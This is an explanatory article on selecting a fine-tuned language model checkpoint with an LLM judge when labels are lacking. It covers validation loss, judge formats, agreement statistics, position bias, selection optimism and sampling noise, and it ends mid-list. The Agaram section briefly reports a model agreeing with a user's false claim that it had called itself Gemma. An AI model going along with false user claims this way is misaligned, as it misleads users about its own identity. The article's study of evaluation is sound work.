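# Choosing a model checkpoint with an LLM judge when there are no ground-truth labels

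## Checkpoints, validation labels and language models as judges

Checkpoint selection means choosing which saved version of a language model to keep after training. Developers usually score each version on examples not used in training. For arithmetic or multiple-choice questions, they count right answers. Advice, summaries and conversation often have no right answers, so many developers now use a second language model, known as a judge, to read the outputs and score them. A judge is cheap and fast, but the version it scores highest may not be the best.

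### Checkpoints and early stopping

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. The training program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. The ordered series of checkpoints from one training run is a trajectory. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) used supervised fine-tuning, which further trains an already capable model on prompts paired with good answers. They saved a checkpoint every 25 steps in runs of roughly 250 or 750 steps, which gave them between 10 and 31 candidates per run.

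Users normally get one model, so someone has to choose a checkpoint. The final checkpoint is the default and often a decent choice, but the candidates differ. Across 75 trajectories, Chang and colleagues measured a median accuracy gap of 3.5 percentage points between a run's best and worst checkpoints. Part of any such gap is due to chance, because the test is finite.

Early stopping is a way to choose a checkpoint during training. The developer sets aside some examples, called the validation set, and periodically measures the model's error on them, for instance every fifth epoch (an epoch is one full pass through the training data). In the simplest version, the developer stops training as soon as the error is higher than at the previous check and goes back to the weights from that check. This is meant to limit overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training examples by fitting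 their accidental features but gets worse on other examples. Because validation error tends to fluctuate, practical rules usually require more than one bad reading before training stops.

Both early stopping and choosing afterwards need a selection signal, a number by which to compare checkpoints.

### Validation loss, and why it can rise while answers improve

The traditional signal is validation loss. A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To compute the loss, one takes a reference answer from the validation set, looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually comes next, and averages the negative logarithms:

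loss = −(1/N) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token N)]

Suppose the reference has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the loss, which is their average, is 0.77. Researchers also call this loss negative log-likelihood, or NLL. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.15. Both numbers are higher when the model gives the reference text a lower probability.

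This calculation does not use the text the model would generate on its own. For example, the reference answer to a question about getting a stain out of wool might begin "Blot", while another good answer begins "Soak". If an early checkpoint gives "Blot" a probability of 0.10 and a later one, which favors "Soak", gives it only 0.01, the loss at that position doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, even though a reader would be equally happy with either answer.

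Something similar happens even where each question has one correct final answer. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 300 hard science questions and tested it on the rest of the set. Between the second and tenth epochs, perplexity on the reference reasoning rose from 4.5 to 40.5, while accuracy rose from 21.6% to 25.0%. They explain that the reference shows only one of several valid routes to the answer, and the model had come to assign very high probability to its own route, which was often different.

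Earlier studies of open-ended answers also found that validation loss can worsen while rated quality improves. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs. Validation loss showed overfitting after the first epoch, but further training improved the ratings people gave. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that perplexity on 2,000 held-out forum answers rose along with the quality of their model's responses, as graded by ChatGPT, so they picked checkpoints by hand instead. In *Instruct-SkillMix*, Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024) found that the lowest-loss checkpoint beat a comparison model 16.5% of the time according to an LLM judge, compared with 29.8% for a much later checkpoint.

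O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) provide the broadest recent evidence in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained models on four commercial tasks for one, two, four and eight epochs. In every combination of model, method and task, the loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then climbed, by 40–120% on the harder tasks, while the judged task score held steady or rose through eight epochs. This result should be discounted somewhat, because the training answers had been revised repeatedly until they passed the same evaluation that later served as the judge. Longer training also did damage that the judged task score did not reflect. One model's score on IFEval, a separate test of general instruction-following, fell from 0.73 at two epochs to 0.34 at eight.

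So a rising loss is sometimes a sign that the model has become worse. Ruan and colleagues compared an epoch-3 checkpoint with an epoch-10 checkpoint that scored about the same on familiar maths problems. The later checkpoint scored 2.1 points lower on average on maths tests unlike its training data, and 1.7 points lower when a harmless introductory phrase preceded the answer.

Loss also works well for some comparisons. O'Neill and colleagues varied only the learning rate and batch size, keeping the model, data and training method fixed, and found that runs with lower loss tended to have higher judged quality. The rank correlations were between −0.38 and −0.88, where −1 means exactly opposite orderings. These runs all lasted a single epoch. Loss therefore seems reasonable for comparing short runs of equal length but poor for comparing checkpoints within one long run, which is what checkpoint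 selection requires. Even on tasks with answer keys, Chang and colleagues found that the lowest-loss checkpoint was on average 0.76 points less accurate than the last one.

### Tasks without an answer key

If loss is unreliable, the obvious alternative is to check the answers each checkpoint writes. That works for arithmetic but not for most of what people ask. Of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected, about 57% asked for open-ended generation or brainstorming, and about 18% for classification or question answering.

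One of their illustrative prompts asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Two excellent replies might share no ideas. Summaries are a little more constrained, but two good summaries of a long report can still keep different points. In a dialogue, the best next reply depends on what the other person wants, which may not be clear yet. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an output shares with a reference, so they would give a good reply a low score if it differed from the reference. *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey of judging methods by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), gives this weakness on open-ended tasks as a main reason for the turn to language models.

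Human raters cannot always provide a single correct verdict. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task indeterminate when more than one rating is right. For example, a comment may be toxic in one cultural setting and harmless in another. If the form allows only "yes" or "no", a careful rater who thinks both are defensible must pick one, so the record shows a firm opinion that the rater did not hold.

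"No labels" can mean several things. A team may have only prompts, like the 50 development prompts in *LIMA*, which came without reference answers, so it can't compute a validation loss. It may have reference answers but no human verdicts on what its checkpoints produce. Or it may have too few verdicts. With 50 prompts, one changed verdict moves the score by two points, which may be more than the difference between two neighbouring checkpoints. Human verdicts also go out of date quickly because every new checkpoint produces new answers, and judging 20 checkpoints on 200 prompts means reading 4,000 of them.

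### What a judge does

A judge is a language model that scores or compares other models' outputs. It may be a general chat model given written criteria, or a model trained to judge. For example, Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model on people's rankings to give any answer a single score, and used that score to choose their fine-tuned checkpoint. Li and colleagues write the general case as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidate answers and R is the result. The three usual formats differ in the number of candidates.

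In pointwise judging, the judge scores one answer at a time. For example, it might rate the helpfulness of a reply about the wool stain as 4 on the 1-to-6 scale that Zhou and colleagues used. In pairwise judging, it compares two replies to the same question, A and B, and returns "A is better", "B is better" or "neither". In listwise judging, it ranks several replies, for example in the order C, A, E, B, D.

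The formats require different numbers of calls to the judge. For ten checkpoints and 200 prompts, pointwise judging takes 2,000 calls. Comparing every checkpoint with every other takes 45 pairs times 200 prompts, or 9,000 calls. Sorting methods that skip some pairs are risky because a judge's preferences can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A. Many teams avoid this problem by comparing each checkpoint with one fixed baseline, which again takes 2,000 calls.

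Pairwise, pointwise and listwise judging also differ in reliability. According to a review of earlier work in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), pairwise verdicts agree better with people because the judge can compare the two answers, but they are also more sensitive to superficial traits such as wordiness and tone. Pointwise scores are easier to inflate with answers written to fool the judge. Listwise judging provides the most context but is the hardest task, and its results depend more on the order of the answers.

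### Measuring preference and agreement

Win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers a checkpoint's answer to a baseline answer. If a checkpoint wins on 55 of 100 prompts, ties on 10 and loses on 35, its win rate is 55%. Some authors count a tie as half a win, which would make it 60%, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. Win rate also depends on the baseline. Against a very weak one, every checkpoint wins almost every time, and the differences between checkpoints almost disappear. Ouyang and colleagues chose a baseline that performed near the middle of the models they compared.

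Percent agreement measures how often the judge chooses the same answer as a person. If they match on 8 of 10 pairs, agreement is 80%. Human raters also disagree with each other, and those who supplied training data to Ouyang's team agreed only about 73% of the time.

Raw agreement is flattering when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

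Suppose a person and a judge each pass 90 of 100 answers and agree on 84. Two raters who passed answers at random at that rate would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.11, barely better than chance. If each had passed half the answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

Kendall's tau compares two rankings, which is often closer to what one wants to know about checkpoints. It subtracts the number of pairs that the rankings put in opposite orders from the number they put in the same order, then divides by the total number of pairs. If people rank four checkpoints A, B, C, D and the judge ranks them A, C, B, D, only B and C are reversed among the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. A judge that ranked them B, A, C, D would also get 0.67 but would pick the wrong checkpoint, so a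 fairly high tau does not guarantee that the judge puts the best checkpoint first.

### From a higher score to a better checkpoint

Suppose a judge compares each of two checkpoints with the same baseline on 200 prompts. Checkpoint 8 wins 108 times (54%) and checkpoint 5 wins 100 times (50%). The developer reasons that the judge prefers checkpoint 8, so it is better, and keeps it. This inference depends on four premises.

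1. The score difference is not chance. Only eight prompts separate the two checkpoints here, and a different 200 prompts might put checkpoint 5 ahead.

2. The judge's preferences match people's. More prompts are no help with this one. With 20,000 of them the developer would know the judge's preferences very precisely and would have learned nothing about anyone else's.

3. The judge's errors fall equally on all candidates. No judge matches people perfectly, but an error common to every checkpoint is harmless: if the judge overrates both by five points, their order survives. Suppose instead that checkpoint 8 has drifted towards longer answers, which this judge overrates, and gets six undeserved points while checkpoint 5 gets one. The true win rates are then 48% and 49%, and the developer has kept the worse model. Each checkpoint's undeserved points are its judge bias. The gap between the two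 biases, five points in this case, is the differential bias, and it has reversed the order because it exceeds the four-point gap in scores.

4. Choosing by the score has not used up its value. The top score among many candidates is usually top partly through luck, so it overstates the winner's quality, an effect known as selection optimism. When Chang and colleagues picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half of a test set, it beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half and by 0.05 points on the other. They had answer keys. With a judge, selection can also favour checkpoints whose answers happen to benefit from the judge's mistakes, and fresh prompts will not expose that if the same judge scores them.

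## Using a judge's score to choose a checkpoint

To choose a checkpoint with a judge, a developer gives every checkpoint the same prompts, has the judge score the answers, and keeps the checkpoint with the best total. Each step involves decisions that can change which checkpoint is chosen, so it is best to make them before seeing any scores.

The choice of checkpoint depends on how the model will be used. A model that goes straight to users should already write good answers. A model that will go on to reinforcement learning, where it generates answers and training reinforces the highly rewarded ones, only has to be a good starting point. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that the models that score best after supervised fine-tuning do not usually become the best models after reinforcement learning. Extra epochs of fine-tuning kept improving the scores while validation loss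 rose, and the overtrained models had less potential to improve later. Validation loss is therefore useful when choosing a checkpoint for reinforcement learning. The rest of this section assumes that the checkpoint will go straight to users.

### Prompts and decoding settings

The developer first sets aside prompts that were not used in training. Ouyang and colleagues split their customer prompts by user, so no user had prompts in both the training and validation sets. This is stricter than removing exact duplicates, since one customer may send many similar requests. A developer without customer data can generate prompts instead. In *PragReST* (2026), which is about teaching models to understand implied meaning, the model wrote new questions. The researchers drew 100 from each of six categories, discarded any that matched a training question, and used the same set for all checkpoints of a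 given model.

It helps to hold out two sets of prompts, one for choosing the checkpoint and one for measuring its quality, because selection inflates the chosen checkpoint's score on the first set. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) used 64 prompts in each set. In 71 of 72 selections, the chosen checkpoint also had the highest estimated quality on the second set.

Decoding settings control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 0, it always takes the most probable token. Above 0, it draws tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and less probable tokens appear more often as the temperature rises. *PragReST* used a temperature of 0, one answer per question and a limit of 2,048 tokens. In their final tests, Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 with the same limit, excluded the least probable tokens and penalized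 repetition.

Every checkpoint needs the same generation settings. If one checkpoint had to stop after 500 tokens and another after 2,048, the difference in their scores would partly reflect those limits. The settings should also match the ones users will get, because the best checkpoint at temperature 0 may not be the best at 0.7.

### The comparison answer and the judge's instructions

A pointwise judge can score the answers as they are, but a pairwise judge also needs a baseline, or anchor, to compare them with. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 anchors on Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark for chat models, and compared the resulting rankings with human ones. The choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge. The best and worst models made poor anchors, probably for the same reason that a very weak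 baseline does, so a checkpoint from the middle of the same training run seems a sensible default. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also calculated that standard benchmarks have too few prompts to reliably separate closely matched models, as neighbouring checkpoints often are.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* points out that the ranking can also depend on the choice of anchor if the judge's preferences are circular. For example, if the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, using B as the anchor ranks A above C, even though the judge would choose C in a direct comparison. When two checkpoints have similar scores against the anchor, comparing them directly is a quick check.

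The judge should see each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, because many judges favor a particular position. Suppose a checkpoint wins in both orders on 90 of 200 prompts and loses in both on 70. On the other 40, the judge chooses whichever answer comes first. The checkpoint's win rate would be 65% if its answer always came first and 45% if it always came second. Counting each of the 40 inconsistent results as a tie, worth half a win, gives 55%.

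Telling the judge to ignore the order is a weaker remedy. The Collective Intelligence Project's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* describes a prompt that was meant to remove bias but made a model's choices less balanced, with option A chosen only 26.6% of the time. The project also found that models changed their classification of the same ambiguous item almost every time the prompt template or the order of the categories changed.

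For the same reason, the judge's instructions have to stay fixed for the whole comparison. *From Weak Task Specifications to Scientific Extraction Agents* (2026) describes a system that revises its rubric, the list of criteria the judge applies, after each round of optimization. A version that scores 80 under one rubric may be worse than one that scores 75 under a stricter rubric, so the system freezes the last rubric and rescores every saved version with it before choosing. These versions are prompts and data schemas, not model weights, but the same problem arises if a developer edits the rubric or the provider updates the judge during a training run.

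### A rule fixed in advance

The developer then combines the verdicts into one number per checkpoint, usually a mean score or a win rate, and applies a selection rule. The simplest rule is to take the checkpoint with the highest number, but it still needs a way to break ties. *PragReST* chooses the later checkpoint because it has had more training. *InfoMem* (2026), which trains models to work through long documents, chooses the earlier one because it may generalize better. Both arguments are plausible, but the developer needs to choose between them before seeing the benchmark results. Otherwise, the developer can pick whichever tie-break gives the more impressive figure. Chang and colleagues went further in one experiment by fixing the whole protocol before training began and their choice of checkpoints before running the final test.

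A rule can also turn out to be unworkable. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil-language model, describes one that the developers wrote before the pilot runs. To be eligible, a checkpoint had to keep its translation scores within one point of an earlier checkpoint's, do no worse at using tools, and pass checks on how it described its identity and handled crises. The developers would then choose the earliest eligible checkpoint within two points of the best chat score.

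No checkpoint was eligible under the developers' written rule. Those from step 700 to step 1,029 failed only one identity question, in which a user falsely told the model that it had earlier called itself Gemma, a Google model. The model agreed. The developers waived that question, chose step 700, and listed the waiver among five departures from their plans. Because the rule was written down, readers can see that the developers made an exception.

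### Early examples: InstructGPT and LIMA

InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022, is an early example of using a trained judge to choose a checkpoint. They trained a reward model on human rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts, and chose the checkpoint by its reward score on validation prompts rather than by validation loss, which was rising.

The InstructGPT team also used the reward model's score to prepare the models they compared InstructGPT against. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, and again kept the checkpoints that the reward model scored highest. To help the original GPT-3 follow instructions, two team members each spent an hour trying to write a good introductory text, and the team chose the text that led to the highest reward model score.

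However, the main comparison between the finished models used people's ratings of answers to separate prompts. The reward model's mistakes could affect which checkpoint entered that comparison but could not directly inflate the result. Some later projects lacked this important safeguard.

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA for 15 epochs and manually chose a checkpoint between the fifth and tenth, using 50 development prompts. They gave no further detail about how they chose, so another team could not repeat the choice exactly. The same group of researchers wrote the development prompts and 200 of the training prompts, while a second group wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts. Crowd workers compared the final model with its competitors, and GPT-4 then repeated the comparisons.

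### Instruct-SkillMix: 15 checkpoints and one judge

*Instruct-SkillMix* contains an unusually complete record of selection by a general-purpose judge. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for 15 epochs on 4,000 examples written by GPT-4-Turbo, and saved a checkpoint after each epoch. Each checkpoint answered 100 held-out prompts, and the judge compared its answers with GPT-4-Turbo's. The researchers selected a checkpoint by its length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often it would win if both answers were equally long. This took 1,500 comparisons, less than twice the 805 needed to test a single checkpoint on AlpacaEval 2.0, the public benchmark they used for the final result.

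The judge's scores led them to epoch 11, while the lowest validation loss would have led them to the much weaker epoch 2. They published the results for all 15 epochs, including these five (all win rates are length-controlled):

| Epoch | Validation loss | Win rate on 100 held-out prompts | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 20.4% | 16.5% |
| 8 | 1.78 | 44.1% | 30.1% |
| 11 | 2.19 | 52.8% | 29.8% |
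| 14 | 2.24 | 38.5% | 30.4% |
| 15 | 2.24 | 44.1% | 30.8% |

This is strong evidence against choosing by loss in this run. A more recent study of AI agents, *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), found a similar pattern using task success instead of a judge. In 10 of 11 runs, the loss was lowest after the first epoch, but the best checkpoint always came from the third epoch or later.

The *Instruct-SkillMix* results are much weaker evidence that the judge can pick the best of the later checkpoints. From epoch 7 onwards, win rates ranged from 38.5% to 52.8% on the 100 held-out prompts but only from 28.1% to 30.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Epoch 14 was the worst of these nine checkpoints on the held-out prompts and the second best on AlpacaEval. Epoch 11 was clearly the best on the held-out prompts but came fifth on AlpacaEval. Epoch 15, the last checkpoint, did best on AlpacaEval, so keeping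 it would have worked slightly better than following the judge. Almost all of the 13-point gain over epoch 2 came from training for longer, and the judge's choice among the later epochs added nothing.

*Instruct-SkillMix* also states that epoch 11 had the best raw win rate on AlpacaEval, at 35.08%, but its own table gives 35.6% for epoch 8.

Another problem is that one version of GPT-4-Turbo both chose the checkpoint and scored the final result, while another version wrote the training examples. If the two versions favor the same style, the student model could learn that style from the examples, and the style could then raise its scores in both checkpoint selection and the final benchmark.

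The researchers tested for favoritism within the GPT-4 family by having Claude 3 Opus, a model from a different company, regrade six finished models. Claude gave their models higher win rates than GPT-4 had, so such favoritism does not seem to explain the results. Their models also remained well ahead of two older chat models, but the order of their own three models changed. GPT-4 ranked the one trained on 2,000 examples first (31.6%), followed by those trained on 4,000 (29.8%) and 1,000 (27.5%). Claude ranked the 4,000-example model first (44.2%) and the 2,000-example model last (38.3%). Checkpoints from one run are likely to be at least as similar as those three models, and the researchers did not have Claude regrade the 15 epochs.

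### Meta AI's multi-stage procedure

When checkpoints are this close, a developer can use more of the judge's time on the leading candidates. Xu, Li and Salas (2026) describe such a system from Meta AI in *Robust Checkpoint Selection for Multimodal LLMs via Multi-Stage Evaluation and Stability-Aware Ranking*. They tested it on versions of a model that answers questions about images, using about 2,400 realistic questions, many of which required reading text in a photograph. The judge's rubric covered relevance, factual accuracy, clarity, handling of unsupported requests and invented details. When answers were otherwise comparable, the judge favored the one with more support in the image.

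The system first averages each checkpoint's pointwise scores to eliminate the clearly weak ones. These scores were too erratic to distinguish between the strongest checkpoints. For one question about a receipt, the judge gave different scores to different wordings of the correct amount, $15.12, and still gave wrong answers 0.40 to 0.55.

For each question, the judge then ranks the answers from the remaining four to six checkpoints together. The system converts the ranks to points and averages each checkpoint's points over all questions. With five checkpoints, for example, first place might earn four points and last place none. Finally, the judge compares the checkpoints with the closest scores in pairs, and people check a few cases that remain uncertain.

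To find out how much the winner depended on the particular questions, Xu and colleagues repeated the evaluation on subsets of 500 to 800 questions. They called the measure top-1 consistency, meaning roughly how often the same checkpoint came first:

| Judging method | Top-1 consistency | Average confidence in the order of two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Listwise | 0.82 | 0.83 |
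| Pairwise, final candidates | 0.89 | 0.92 |

This measure is useful because a ranking can be fairly stable overall while its first place keeps changing. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found this pattern when ranking prompts rather than checkpoints. The improvement from pointwise to listwise judging is large, though there is evidence that pointwise scores can rank whole systems well. The further rise to 0.89 is harder to interpret because the pairwise stage has fewer checkpoints to choose from, and even random choices would agree more often with two candidates than with six.

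The confidence figures in the last column rest on an idea called the bootstrap. The system draws a new sample from the judged questions, with replacement, so that some questions appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the difference between checkpoints A and B and repeats this many times. The confidence that A beats B is the share of samples in which A comes out ahead:

P(A > B) = (number of samples in which A leads) / (total number of samples)

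If checkpoint A leads in 830 of 1,000 resamples of the judge's scores, the confidence in A is 0.83. Resampling doesn't assume that the scores follow a bell curve, and they often don't. Xu and colleagues report that resampling matched the observed order of checkpoints better than a bell-curve calculation did (0.88 versus 0.62). However, the observed order also came from repeated subsampling, which gave resampling an advantage.

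They also proposed an alternative to the mean score, to penalize checkpoints that sometimes fail badly:

S = P50 − β(P50 − P20) + γ(P80 − P50)

P50 is the median score, P20 is the score that 20% of answers fall below, and P80 is the score that 80% fall below. The weight β sets how much bad answers count, and γ sets how much good answers count. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, for example, a checkpoint with P20, P50 and P80 of 0.40, 0.80 and 0.90 gets 0.80 − 0.5(0.80 − 0.40) + 0.2(0.90 − 0.80) = 0.62. A steadier checkpoint with 0.70, 0.78 and 0.85 gets about 0.75, so it ranks higher despite its lower median. In the reported tests, using this score raised ranking stability from 0.76 to 0.85 and cut the "worst-case error rate" from 18.3% to 11.7%.

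The choice of questions also affected how stable the ranking was. In many of the original photographs, the text was so blurred or obstructed that even a person could not tell whether an answer was right. On this data, repeated evaluations reversed the order of two checkpoints 32.5% of the time. After Xu and colleagues removed the unreadable images but kept the difficult, legible ones, the figure fell to 11.2%.

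That is a good reason to remove questions nobody can judge, but users will still upload blurred photographs, and a checkpoint that reports the text as unreadable is better than one that invents it. A selection set without such images provides little evidence about this difference, so a developer who cares about it should test it separately.

### Why a stable judge can be wrong

Xu and colleagues conclude that their full procedure agrees best with human judgment, but none of their tables reports that agreement. The tables show how consistently the judge reaches the same result, which it could do even if that result were wrong.

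Suppose people would prefer checkpoint A's answers on 60% of prompts, but the judge picks checkpoint B's on 60% because B writes in a more confident tone, which the judge scores as accuracy. In a random subset of 600 prompts, B will win about 360, with a standard deviation of about 12. B would lose its lead only if it won 60 fewer. The judge will therefore choose B almost every time, and both top-1 consistency and bootstrap confidence will be close to 1.

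Suppose a second judge makes many random errors but lacks this bias, and prefers A on 51% of prompts. It will choose A in only about two-thirds of the subsets. It is less stable than the first judge by every measure, but it picks the right checkpoint much more often. A larger margin doesn't show that a judge is more accurate, either. In the Meta AI study, the 2k checkpoint beat the 12k checkpoint in 57% of comparisons under pointwise scoring and in 69% under listwise ranking. Without human verdicts, we cannot tell whether the extra 12 points reflect better judgment or a stronger bias.

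One of the study's examples shows how such an error might arise. Given an image of a table that people could not read, all the checkpoints produced similar interpretations, and the pointwise judge scored two of them 0.92 and 0.88 because they sounded plausible. Repeating that evaluation would probably produce high scores again.

The danger is greater when the judge that selects the checkpoint also supplied the reward during reinforcement learning, as in *PragReST*. Using new questions does not remove the danger, because the judge can wrongly accept the same kinds of answers again. When two of the *PragReST* researchers checked 100 examples, they rejected about 22% of the answers that the judge had accepted. However, the team also tested the chosen model on four separate benchmarks afterwards.

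Measuring a judge's stability and accuracy separately avoids confusing the two. *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, ran the same judge three times on four systems. The ranking was identical each time, and the standard deviations of the overall scores were between 0.3 and 0.6 points. The researchers treated this only as evidence that the judge was repeatable, and ran a separate study with human experts to check whether its rankings were right.

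## Sampling noise and how much selection can gain

Even a judge that agreed perfectly with people would sometimes choose the wrong checkpoint, because it compares them on only a sample of the prompts users will send. How much this matters depends on the size of the sampling noise relative to the real differences between checkpoints.

### The best of ten noisy scores

Suppose a training run has produced ten checkpoints. Their true win rates, meaning the rates they would reach on an unlimited supply of prompts, average 50% and have a standard deviation of 1 point. The developer scores each checkpoint on 500 prompts. For a win rate near 50%, the random error has a standard deviation of

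√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 0.0224, or 2.24 points

The noise has a standard deviation of 2.24 points, more than twice the 1-point standard deviation of the true win rates the developer hopes to tell apart. Variances of independent quantities add, so the observed win rates have a variance of 1² + 2.24² = 6 and a standard deviation of √6 = 2.45 points.

The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winning checkpoint will therefore score about 1.54 × 2.45 = 3.8 points above average. Most of that lead is luck. Only one of the six units of variance comes from real differences in quality, and on average the same fraction of a checkpoint's lead is real:

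shrinkage factor = true variance / (true variance + noise variance) = 1 / (1 + 5) = 1/6

The winner's real lead is 3.8 / 6, or about 0.6 points. The remaining 3 points or so are selection optimism. Selection still helped, but a developer who knew the true win rates would have gained 1.54 points.

The same calculation for other numbers of prompts gives:

| Prompts | Noise in each score | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's real lead |
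|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 7.8 points | 0.3 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 3.8 points | 0.6 points |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 2.3 points | 1.0 points |
| 8,000 | 0.6 points | 1.8 points | 1.3 points |

The winner's apparent lead shrinks as its real lead grows, so a large winning margin on a small set of prompts is suspect. Bootstrap confidence, which the Meta AI team used, does not correct for this because it resamples the same prompts that favored the winner by chance.

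Adding candidates raises both the real lead and the apparent lead. The expected maximum is 1.03 standard deviations above the mean for four checkpoints and 1.77 for sixteen. With 500 prompts, going from four to sixteen would raise the real lead from 0.4 to 0.7 points and the apparent lead from 2.5 to 4.3. In practice the real lead would probably rise less, because checkpoints saved close together are nearly identical.

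Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested this kind of calculation on a related problem. They had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, scored four rewrites at a time on tasks with known answers, and checked every rewrite on 600 other questions. When 16 questions were used for selection, the top-scoring rewrite kept only 1–51% of its lead over the average rewrite on the 600 other questions, depending on the model and task. Using variances estimated from the same runs, the bell-curve formula predicted this fraction with an average error of about 6 percentage points. It overestimated the fraction where a few rewrites were catastrophically bad, which a bell curve does not allow for.

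Reusing the same questions across rounds of selection made the inflation worse. By the end of these runs, the score on the reused questions exceeded accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Hu and Tang also tried several stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, including statistical tests, but none reliably did better over a whole run than keeping whichever version scored higher.

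When Hu and Tang scored the first and current instructions on 64 questions they had never used for selection, the average bias in the reported gain disappeared. A typical single estimate was still off by about 6 points, so a second set of prompts has to be fairly large to be useful. Multiplying by the shrinkage factor also makes the reported gain more realistic, but it does not improve the choice. If all the scores are equally noisy, it shrinks every lead by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same.

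### Scoring every checkpoint on the same prompts

The example above treated each checkpoint's sampling error as independent, as if each had its own 500 prompts. But checkpoints that answer the same prompts share some of that error. If the sample happens to contain many prompts that the baseline answers very well, all ten win rates fall together and their order stays the same.

The variance of the difference between checkpoints A and B is

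Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × correlation × SD(A) × SD(B)

The standard error of the difference is √(5 + 5) = 3.2 points with separate prompts, where the correlation is zero, and √(5 + 5 − 5) = 2.2 points with shared prompts and a correlation of 0.5. Both designs use the same number of verdicts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the paired comparison, which uses shared prompts, whenever feasible.

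A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable guess. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests with right answers. On many tests, the variance of the paired difference was about equal to the variance of one model's score, which implies a correlation near 0.5. If that holds for the ten checkpoints, half the noise variance is common to all of them and cannot affect their order, so using the same prompts for every checkpoint improves the choice as much as doubling the number of prompts would. The shrinkage factor rises from 1/6 to 1 / (1 + 2.5), or 0.29. The winner's apparent lead falls to 2.9 points, and its real lead rises to 0.8.

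Small differences are still hard to confirm. At the same correlation, a developer needs about 10,000 prompts for a 1-point difference between two checkpoints to equal two standard errors.

Some of the remaining noise comes from the answers, because each checkpoint samples its replies at random at temperatures above 0. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint does not cancel this noise. Wang found that it is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging several answers to each question can help a great deal. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, an unpaired test could detect a difference between two typical models only if it was at least about 11 points. Pairing lowered this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaged answers lowered it to between 2 and 4.

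Lowering the temperature doesn't always reduce the total noise. On another coding test, answers varied less at a temperature of 0.2 than at 0.8, but the results depended more on which questions were in the test, so the total noise was about the same.

Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints can also substitute for sampling repeated answers. Wang used 500 software-repair tasks to compare two training runs that began from the same checkpoint. With one attempt per task, the runs differed by 1.7 standard errors. When Wang averaged the results over five consecutive checkpoints, they differed by 3.5 standard errors. A developer could average a judge's scores along a single run in the same way. This would help find a good stretch of training, but it could not show which checkpoint in that stretch was best.

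### When the judge changes its verdict

A judge can give different verdicts on the same answers. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts three times, with identical instructions and a temperature of 0. The overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. Between pairs of runs, the verdict changed among win, tie and loss on an average of 21.2% of prompts.

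The overall score moved so little because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. Most of these changes were into or out of a tie, and only about 2% of prompts switched from a win for one model to a win for the other. Still, a one-point shift matters when the candidates are close. On a leaderboard of 28 models, the three runs ranked the same model 11th, 7th and 11th. Similarly, *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran its judge ten times and found that the uncertainty was small compared with the full range of scores but about as large as the gap between neighbouring models.

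Other studies also found inconsistent verdicts, at rates that depended on the judge and on how close the answers were:

- Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three judges three times each on pairs of conversations. The most consistent, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.
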